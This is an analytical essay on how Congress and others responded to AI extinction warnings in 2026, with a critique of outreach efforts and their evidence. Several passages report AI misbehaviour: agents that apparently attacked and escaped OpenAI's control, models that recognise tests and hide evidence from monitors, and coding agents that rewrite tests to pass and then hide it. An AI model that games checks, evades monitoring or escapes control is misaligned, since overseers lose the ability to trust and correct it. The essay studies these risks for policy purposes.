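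Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging companies to slow down in making their models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Congress returned from its recess two days later, and the House had four working days left before the election campaign. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the next recess until Congress had passed safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

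### Bernie Sanders's private briefing

Senator Bernie Sanders invited all his colleagues to a private briefing on 16 September. In his letter he cited Coxon's post and asked for "SERIOUS discussions", according to *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026). He offered three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the OpenAI incident. The speakers had an hour, and none came from an AI company, as Stan noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026).

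Tegmark's institute had held a conference in Washington the day before, where Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other. Both thought AI was dangerous and distrusted the people selling it, but they disagreed completely about China. Sanders wanted a treaty with Beijing to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips, laboratories and capital, according to The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*.

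Bipartisan agreement was less visible at the briefing. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator who came, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026), which cites NBC News. Some House members also attended. There was no transcript or sworn testimony, so the public knows only what participants told reporters afterwards.

Hinton told them that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. NDTV Profit reported in *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) that he called the attack by OpenAI's agents a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI was now designing better AI. His deadline depends on his view that superintelligence may be only a few years away. The probability usually attributed to him is a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction within a few decades, which Sanders quoted to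 the Senate in December.

Elizabeth Warren said afterwards that only minutes remained to gain real control over AI agents. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* reports that Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, compared recent events to science fiction and said people must control AI, not the reverse, and that Sanders sensed growing urgency among his colleagues. Tegmark told Fox Business that concern was finally breaking through in Washington and that he wanted an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*).

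These remarks don't show that the briefing changed anyone's mind. Lieu was already promoting a bill on shutting down AI systems. Sanders had proposed a pause before Coxon resigned and had announced, before Hinton spoke to his colleagues, that he would try to ban superintelligence. The briefing may have given its audience better arguments, but most of the Republicans whose votes would be needed to pass a law weren't there.

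### Testimony in the Senate and in New York

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, testified on 30 September to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. Three weeks earlier, its chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, had opened an investigation into the OpenAI attack. Kokotajlo published his opening statement as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*.

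He gave about a 50% chance that companies will have automated the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028, which is somewhat later than in *AI 2027*. He compared the people in such a company to a board of directors whose employees are all AIs, and said they would rely on explanations written by those AIs. He gave no probability of catastrophe in the statement. For his forecast to lead to disaster, the AIs would also have to have the wrong goals, and people would have to fail to notice in time.

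Kokotajlo gave three reasons why people might fail to notice. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which the International AI Safety Report had also described. Researchers have been able to follow models' thinking by reading the reasoning the models write out, but he expects this to stop working. And models that are very good at hacking could hide the evidence. He added that the agents in the OpenAI attack had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

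His two requests were more specific than anything reported from Sanders's briefing. The first was for far more transparency. OpenAI had let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on the premises. The second was to move computing power away from AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half of theirs for it, and suggested 10% as an example. The companies could use the rest to serve customers or study safety. He also proposed judging whether talk of "pacing" is sincere by whether progress towards automated research visibly slows.

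A viewer who commented under the statement said that the other witnesses were Paul Ohm and Chris Painter, and that Hawley wanted clear liability for harm caused by AI. Kokotajlo thought liability was necessary but not enough, because companies would still gain so much from being first.

Kokotajlo appeared again five days later, with Coxon, at a New York City Council hearing. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told the council that America could be "racing to build" its own adversary, one that might become a greater threat than China. Unlike Sanders, the council also heard from the companies. A city has little power over how they train models, but it can require executives to answer questions on the record. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath, according to dpa-AFX (2026), though SpaceXAI, the new name of Musk's company, ignored a subpoena. Council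 officials pressed the witnesses on whether they could quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Google's witness asked for a federal framework, and Julie Menin, the council's speaker, criticised the reliance on voluntary safeguards.

### What the government adopted

The Trump administration introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models in early August, before Coxon resigned. On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord on internal and external safety audits. Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

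By December the White House's Super Intelligence Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the 31st, Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This gives the accord practical force, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one, a familiar problem in accounting.

The accord owed more to the companies and to Speaker Johnson's preferences than to the scientists. Johnson had said on 13 September that he wanted to meet the leading AI executives and had raised the idea with Trump. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that he spoke of a "partnership" with the companies. Hinton had asked for a slowdown and Sanders for a ban, but the accord contains neither. Amodei, Altman and Musk all signed it, though they had just called for a slower pace.

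### What members of Congress proposed

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published their bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The EU's AI Act presumes that models above the same threshold pose systemic risks. By most estimates GPT-4 passed it in 2023, so the pause would also affect systems well short of superintelligence.

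The bill's wording may reflect ControlAI's outreach. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. ControlAI's British bill had proposed regulating "precursors" of superintelligence since May, and ControlAI had given a draft ban to congressional offices. "Precursor" is uncommon enough in this context to suggest that somebody in Sanders's or Casar's office had read ControlAI's text or spoken to someone who had. However, the two lists of precursors differ, and Sanders credited scientists with developing the bill.

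Most other proposals would regulate advanced AI without banning it.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Developers must be able to shut their systems down; the Homeland Security secretary could order a shutdown in certain catastrophes |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in June and revised by December | Obernolte (Republican), then Trahan (Democrat) without him | Incident reports, independent audits and emergency orders, but no binding federal safety standards |
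| MONITOR Act, December | Schiff (Democrat) | A licence before any advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft of December | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, liability, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the last three. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit the growth of models' capabilities, or the inputs developers use, and require meaningful human oversight. The centre could use these powers to forbid fully automated AI research. Two months earlier, Kokotajlo had asked for a limit on one such input, computing power, but the sponsors could as easily have taken the idea of pacing from Amodei.

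Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in the middle of 2027, the delayed measures would begin around the end of 2028. Kokotajlo gives even odds that companies will have automated AI research by then.

Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were working on a narrower bill, which would require developers to work with government experts to test for nuclear and biological dangers. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in Cruz's committee. Anthropic, many Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself, according to Gold and Wu. Safety groups were divided over the Sanders bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

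### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This gives them control of the agenda, but ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, so they must win over four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members.

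In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centres, so the result is weak evidence of fear of superintelligence. Reports of the local votes on data centres conflict. Crowell & Moring counts more than 40 successful measures to restrict them, whereas Landes reports about 33 out of 45. Sanders told the Senate that 46 of 47 communities had voted for limits, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Data centres are unpopular on any of these counts, but Landes says voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. In a September poll by AP and NORC, which is better evidence of views on AI itself, 64% said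 AI was developing too fast.

House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen members to write bills and respond quickly to incidents. Some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a select committee on AI because it would take over part of their work. In early December AP found no consensus on which ideas could become law, or on whether federal rules should override state rules. A new group called Irreplaceable had begun a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier AI development.

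By then Congress had passed none of the bills described here. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027.

### Competition with China, and doubts about the warnings

Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He has called the warnings a hoax and written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Johnson argued more carefully that America would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed into emergency regulation, and that lawmakers should treat AI as they had treated earlier technologies.

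Johnson is right that haste produces bad laws, and a pause that bound only American companies could help Chinese ones. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry had objected for this reason to a domestic pause without an international agreement. But Johnson's argument is much weaker against incident reports or outside tests, which would reduce the companies' lead only slightly. Trump himself has said he favours kill switches. By May, his administration had also approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, although none had shipped. Those sales could have helped China more in the race than a duty to report accidents would.

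Other critics questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that have ties to Anthropic staff. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said the decision to leave was his own, though he could still have had help with publicity. He gave up his equity, so he was not trying to raise the value of his shares.

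The suspicion that warnings help the companies is more reasonable when a chief executive gives the warning. OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote on 9 September that "the AI policy window is open" and that the company intended to use it. A company can admit that its product is dangerous and then help to write rules that suit it. Bannon made much the same point from the right when he said that nobody should trust what the heads of these companies say. Their self-interest is a good reason to examine the rules they propose, but it hardly counts against Sanders or Kokotajlo, whose proposals would cost the companies a great deal.

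Some lawmakers did not believe the forecast. Speaking to Solender about Coxon, the senior Democrat on one committee said, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. ControlAI had found that the word "extinction" did not stop British politicians from signing, but this lawmaker's reaction suggests that it still puts off some people, who would not appear on a list of signatories. Atkinson's view of the forecast in April was similar, as is Narayanan and Kapoor's, but all three still want more research into the risks.

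### Four explanations for the rise in attention

People have credited outreach, the incidents, warnings from inside the industry and the election. Each would lead us to expect a different pattern.

| Explanation | When attention should rise | Who should move |
|---|---|---|
| Years of outreach | Gradually, from 2023 | Members who had attended briefings and hearings |
| The incidents | After the disclosures of July and August | Members of both parties who work on security |
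| Insiders and company heads | Just after 8 and 12 September | Members who distrusted campaigners or respected the industry |
| The election | As 3 November approached, then less afterwards | Candidates, mainly from the party out of power |

Coxon's post best fits the timing, since the wave of proposals began the next day, and Sanders cited the post in his invitation. Congress was still in recess, so members' return to Washington can't explain why they reacted to the incidents when they did. Amodei's essay came too late to start the wave, but it made the alarm harder to dismiss as a junior employee's view.

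But insiders had warned of extinction before. Three company heads signed the 2023 statement, and employees published a letter in July 2026, but apparently neither drew responses from dozens of members of Congress within days. The difference in September was that lawmakers had recently learned of AI systems escaping their makers' control. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal both wrote to Altman about the attack the day after Coxon's post. Senate staff seldom prepare an investigation overnight, so Hawley's, at least, was probably already under way. Many of the proposals, such as shutdown powers and incident reports, also respond more directly to the escapes than to anything Coxon wrote.

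Outreach explains little about when attention rose, but it explains more about what members had ready. Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. The week before Coxon resigned, Lieu and Bill Foster had met the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to discuss a select committee. Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored Lieu's bill and became a chair of the new caucus, had asked about AI research beyond human control at the China committee's hearing in 2025. None of this proves that briefers persuaded them, since members interested in AI also seek out hearings on it. Slow persuasion also doesn't easily explain a case like Yassamin Ansari's. At the April roundtable she raised the Iran war, energy use and the climate, and in November she demanded a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

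The election best explains the difference between the parties. Most of the members who spoke up were Democrats, and many promised to act in 2027 while blaming Republicans for doing nothing. The election does not explain why Luna or Cruz spoke up, since their party controlled Congress and its leaders were urging calm. Attention also continued after the vote, when sponsors published stronger bills. This is only moderate evidence against the electoral explanation, because the winners had promises to keep and a scandal over Nvidia's chip exports kept AI in the news.

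## A public lecture at Harvard, and other talks and university programmes

Nobody seems to have surveyed the legislators at Bernie Sanders's private briefing, so it is hard to say whether Hinton changed any minds there. A public talk six months earlier produced better evidence. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. The audience answered the same questions before and after the talk, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results.

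### The talk and the questions

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered Kestin's questions for about 35 and then took audience questions for another 13. Like ControlAI's briefers, he stressed that engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training rewards a measurable proxy for what people want, and a capable system may find a way to get the proxy without doing what people want. Evolution, for example, gave humans a desire for sex because it led to children, and humans then invented contraception. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that he also used coding agents as an example. An agent told to fix a faulty program sometimes rewrites the tests so that the program passes, apologises when the user objects, and then does it again less visibly.

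He proposed stopping the development of superintelligence, either by shutting down advanced research or by locking up the computing power it needs. He thought this would be easier than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, because the chips depend on fragile supply chains. Under his proposal, people could keep chatbots, self-driving cars and medical AI. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data.

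The survey was anonymous. Respondents first estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded, by choosing one of seven ranges from under 5% to above 95%. They then rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to 5, said whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, and gave their occupation. After the event, they also said how much they had heard about the argument before that day.

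About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match the two surveys for 89 people. Half of the 89 worked outside academia, 13 were retired and only four were undergraduates. Seventy-three had already heard at least a moderate amount about the subject, and only one had heard nothing.

### Who changed their answers

The mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer. The counts in this table follow from the percentages Kestin and Soares give for each group.

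| Heard about the argument before | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | not reported |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 |

Attendees who reported knowing less beforehand changed their estimates more. Their initial estimates were not clearly lower than those of other attendees, so they were not just catching up. They may have learned something the others already knew, or they may have had fewer counterarguments to a confident speaker. The survey results are consistent with both explanations. Attendees also rated their earlier knowledge only after the talk, which could account for part of the pattern, since someone who had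 just heard a persuasive new argument might conclude that he had known little before.

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the objections, such as the one about language models. But only two of the ten experts changed their answers. If each was equally likely to go up or down, there was a one-in-four chance that both would go down. The experts were also self-described.

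Mean confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, with the largest rise, 0.80, among people who had heard only a little about the subject. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, although the correlation was weak (0.29, where 1 is perfect). Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but the added confidence is not obviously a good thing. AI researchers disagree widely about this risk, and an hour spent mainly with one of the most pessimistic people in the field is a poor reason for a newcomer to feel much surer about it.

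Before the talk, 93% agreed that the risk should be a global priority, which left almost no room for an increase, and 96% agreed afterwards. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%, or by about 11 people. Respondents did not have to rank AI against housing or health care, so their answers show little about how important they consider it compared with other issues.

### Why the median rose by 20 points

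In their conclusion, Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. The mean of the same answers rose by six points, which sounds like a much smaller change.

The median is the 45th of the 89 answers, ranked from lowest to highest. Respondents chose ranges, and Kestin and Soares coded each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median could therefore take only seven values, and the next one above 50% is 70%. If 44 people had chosen 60% or more before the talk, one more person moving up from the 40–60% range to the next one would have raised the median by 20 points and the mean by about 0.2 points (20 ÷ 89).

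The mean is the better guide here, though the ranges affect it too. Someone whose actual estimate rose from 59% to 61% counts as having moved 20 points, while a rise from 41% to 59% counts as no movement.

### Where "3,734 to 1" comes from

Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise in estimated risk. A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data. Under the first hypothesis, the talk pushed people in no particular direction, so each of the 35 who changed their answer was as likely to go down as up. The probability of any particular sequence of 35 moves is then (1/2)³⁵. Under the second, each had a 29 in 35 chance of going up. Dividing the second probability by the first gives

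(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734.

The trouble is that Kestin and Soares took the figure of 29 in 35 from the answers themselves, as they explain in their methods. No other value would fit the answers as well, so the ratio is the highest any hypothesis of this kind could reach. The same method can never favour the first hypothesis. For the two experts who both moved down, the best-fitting hypothesis is that experts who change their minds always move down, which gives a ratio of 4 to 1 from the equivalent of two coin tosses.

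A fairer test uses a hypothesis that someone could have stated in advance. A person with no idea what share would move up could treat every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely and average the results, which gives about 588 to 1. A prediction that two-thirds of the movers would go up gives about 369 to 1.

These ratios are still large, and chance is a poor explanation for 29 moves up against six down. But the ratio would be the same if people had moved to please the speaker rather than because he had convinced them.

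### What else could explain the rise

Kestin and Soares had no control group. This matters less than it would in a survey with weeks between rounds, because news had little time to change anyone's mind in an hour. The pressure to agree is a bigger concern, because people answered the same questions again just after listening to Soares make his case. Anonymity reduces this pressure, as Kestin and Soares say, but doesn't remove it. Some people may also have thought harder about the question because they had to answer it twice.

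The audience was strongly self-selected. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026) advertised the evening with the claim that the race to build superhuman AI "has put us on the path to extinction". Before Soares spoke, 93% of the respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. The audience differed even more from AI researchers, whose median estimate for a similar question in a 2023 survey was 5%, although that question did not ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded.

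Self-selection makes the result hard to apply to other people, though it does not by itself explain a rise during the evening. A less worried audience would have more room to become worried, but might be less willing to change its mind. Kestin and Soares could also measure change only in people who filled in both surveys. Forty people completed the first survey but had no matching second one. If none of them changed their minds, the share who moved up falls from 33% to 22%, and the mean rise from 6.4 points to 4.4.

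Nobody followed up with the audience, so we don't know how long the six-point change lasted. Both researchers took part in the event they were evaluating. Soares was the speaker, leads an institute that campaigns on the issue and had a book to sell. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the study, especially since Harvard lists *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* as a preprint. The researchers openly discuss most of these problems, but not their own roles.

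The talk probably made some of its audience, mostly people who knew little about the subject, willing to report a higher risk, though part of the rise was probably politeness. A better test would have taken little extra effort. Soares spoke again at Harvard Law School at lunchtime the next day. The organisers could have recruited volunteers willing to attend either talk, assigned half to each at random, and surveyed everyone that morning, before the second talk. The second group would then have been a control group for the first.

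### The book, the radio lectures and the videos

Soares's talk was part of a long publicity tour. In September 2025, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Soares now runs, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the same argument he gave at Harvard. In Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), he compared alignment with computer security to explain why he thinks alignment is nearly impossible at present. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Soares for the Carnegie Endowment, described the book's demand as a binding international freeze on most advanced AI research. Soares also spoke at the University of Texas at Austin in February 2026, at the invitation of the computer scientist Aaronson (2026).

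The book was soon on the New York Times bestseller list, according to Mounk, another interviewer. Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), the notice for his lunchtime talk, adds that politicians had cited the book in Congress and the House of Lords, and that it had "a significant impact on the policy conversation". The citations show that the book reached some legislators or their staff, but the claim of impact comes from an advertisement, and Soares was less satisfied. The Tech reported that he told his audience that people in Washington "still think that the issue is about job loss and the economy". He spoke six months after the book was published and six months before Coxon's resignation.

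In December 2021 the BBC broadcast Stuart Russell's four Reith Lectures, part of an annual series that began in 1948, under the title *Living with Artificial Intelligence*. The middle two dealt with weapons and jobs. In the first and last, he explained why a machine with a fixed objective is dangerous if people have specified the objective badly, and proposed building machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so would be evidence that it was doing something wrong.

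Russell's lectures cannot explain the British government's sentence about non-aligned artificial general intelligence, because the National AI Strategy was published before them, in September 2021. The lectures may have helped make later warnings sound respectable, but an audience figure cannot show that. Their effect on public opinion would have been easier to study than that of most later outreach, because ChatGPT was still almost a year away. A change in opinion between November 2021 and January 2022 would have had fewer other possible explanations than a change in any month of 2026.

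Online video can reach more people than a lecture. AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, turned *AI 2027* into a documentary called *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. In *New Video*, a post about their third film, the makers say the documentary has had more than 10 million views. Their second film, about the day xAI's chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", passed 3 million. They made the third about Soares and Yudkowsky's book because they felt they had kept touching on the main argument without ever going through it in full.

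View counts include repeat viewings and people who stop early. Even so, a video can reach so many more people than a lecture that it matters more overall, despite having a much smaller effect on each viewer. If the Harvard talk raised the estimates of all 180 attendees by six points, which is a generous assumption, the total is 1,080 points. Ten million views would match that if each raised an estimate by about one ten-thousandth of a point. No survey could detect so small a change, so a low measured effect would not prove that the video was a waste of money. A high view count would not prove that it worked, either. Researchers can at least randomise who watches, as they do in survey experiments with shorter messages.

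### Susan Schneider's centre in Florida

The philosopher Susan Schneider combines public events with advice to legislators. She directs Florida Atlantic University's Center for the Future of AI, Mind & Society, which opened in November 2020 as the Center for the Future Mind. She had previously held a research chair at the Library of Congress. In the university's *Center for the Future Mind Attracts Worldwide Attention* (2022), she said that "Congressional understanding of what's ahead is absolutely key to avoiding dystopian scenarios".

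Besides superintelligence, the centre studies brain implants, surveillance, longer lifespans and whether people should merge with machines. Augliere's *Exploring Mind in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes its Public, Media and Congressional Engagement Initiative, which covers advice to Congress, television appearances, interviews and opinion articles. Florida Atlantic University refers to "regular presentations to Congress and their staff".

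Students and the public can attend the centre's talks. Past speakers include Russell, Bengio and Yudkowsky, who explained why he wanted to stop development of AI more sophisticated than GPT-4. The centre also runs a conference, MindFest, and puts the talks online. According to Florida Atlantic University's *Mindfest 2027*, the next conference is due in March 2027, and the public television series *Closer To Truth* interviewed speakers at the last one. Sponsors can pay between $1,000 and $30,000.

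The university has apparently published no evaluation of any of this. Its descriptions of the congressional work do not identify the offices Schneider advised, what she told them or what they did next. An academic who only wants legislators to understand a subject has no equivalent of ControlAI's signatures to count, even if she teaches them more. A short quiz before and after each presentation would cost almost nothing and would begin to measure what the audience learned.

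Other universities' briefings are closer to ordinary teaching. MIT (2026) offered congressional staff a one-hour introduction to how engineers train AI models and how the models can fail. Stanford HAI (2026) invited congressional participants to an August boot camp that covered risk and governance alongside chips, health care and the future of work. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) describes Oxford researchers giving MPs and peers very short briefings about access to the most advanced AI. So a legislator who goes to a university to learn about AI may hear little about extinction.

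### Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre

Huw Price, who had helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also became academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to Price, the Leverhulme Centre opened at Cambridge in October 2016 with a ten-year grant of £10 million. The University of Cambridge says the two centres now belong to the same institute. The Leverhulme Centre has always studied bias, fairness and the effects of AI on democracy alongside longer-term risks. Its researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh have argued that policymakers should not treat the two kinds of risk separately.

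The centre has a more detailed public record of its influence than Schneider's because British universities have to write one. Every few years, a national assessment of research helps decide how much public money each university receives. Universities submit "impact case studies" describing what their research changed outside academia, and the funding gives them good reason to describe their influence generously. UKRI's *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 impact case studies* counts more than 6,000 of these from 2021. Panels grade them but publish only combined results for each department's submission, so readers cannot see how a single claim was judged.

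The University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight* makes its main claim about the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Price had suggested a governance body to the Commons committee that in 2016 called for a standing commission on AI. Civil servants later consulted the Cambridge researchers several times about what the new body should do. Cora Govett, the official whose team set it up, wrote that Cave had "heavily shaped" its early work programme.

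This is better evidence than most AI outreach can offer because it comes from someone who received the advice, but the university included the testimonial to support its own case. In its detailed account, the university says the centre was "partly responsible" for including AI in the new body's remit and was one of many organisations lobbying for it. In the summary and the shorter public version, *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight*, it says the centre's research "led to" that result. The detailed account is more credible. The body never gained legal powers, and the government renamed it in 2024.

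Some of the other claims are weaker. Members of the centre led one of four tracks at a United Nations summit on AI, and the university concludes that their research "set the agenda" for everyone involved in the UN's debate on AI policy. Its evidence is a web page confirming that they led the track. The university also credits a February 2018 workshop, which OpenAI attended, with influencing the charter OpenAI published that April. Both the charter and the centre's research warned against competitive races. But Bostrom had already written about such races in *Superintelligence*, and people at OpenAI had read him. The charter did little to prevent the race that followed.

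The original grant should have run out by about now, and the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* invites donations from philanthropists and companies. Company money would help keep the centre open, but it would also expose it to Metzinger's criticism of industry funding of AI ethics.

The centre's degrees may matter more in the long run than its evidence to committees. University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI* describes a part-time master's course, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms* describes a full-time one that takes nine months. Students write two essays and a dissertation of up to 12,000 words, argue different sides of current controversies and role-play international negotiations. The topics include existential risk, regulation, inequality and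 whether AI systems could have moral status. Students have much more time to consider the objections than a politician does in a 45-minute briefing.

One graduate, Jai Patel, says that the course and the contacts he made helped him get a full-time job at the AI Safety Institute. He is one of three former students the centre quotes, and it has an incentive to choose successful ones because it is recruiting applicants. People who apply for a degree in AI ethics are also likely to seek jobs in AI policy whether or not they get in. The centre could better judge the course's effect by comparing the careers of applicants it narrowly accepted with those of applicants it narrowly rejected. It does not appear to have published such a comparison, and because its classes are small, it would need many years of graduates to make one.

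## Survey experiments on messages about AI risk

The Leverhulme Centre studies both bias and extinction, but critics of the 2023 statements thought that talk of extinction would crowd bias out of public debate. A few weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, the editors of Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and disputes it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in Scientific American. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

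The objection can be strong even if extinction is a real possibility. A minister may have one hour a week for AI. If she spends it on superintelligence, she has no time left for the hiring program that rejects qualified applicants or the fake videos in an election campaign, which harm people who are already alive and easy to find. Delaying action on these harms would also suit AI companies. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), argue that influential governance agendas leave documented harms less visible.

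*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Such talk may have coincided with more hype, investment and attention for technology executives, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the hype and investment, which do not necessarily distract anyone from those harms. The paper accepts that warnings could distract people somewhat if they are very abstract and explicitly play down current harms. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement was abstract but did not mention current harms.

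### Testing the objection with headlines

Critics claim that warnings of extinction make the public less concerned about present harms, and that these warnings take up institutions' time and money. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

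Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, which presented AI as a catastrophic threat to one group, described its immediate harms to another, and described its benefits to the third. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

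The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average answer, compared with the control group. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi did not use that measure in the study.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
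| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would look true by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

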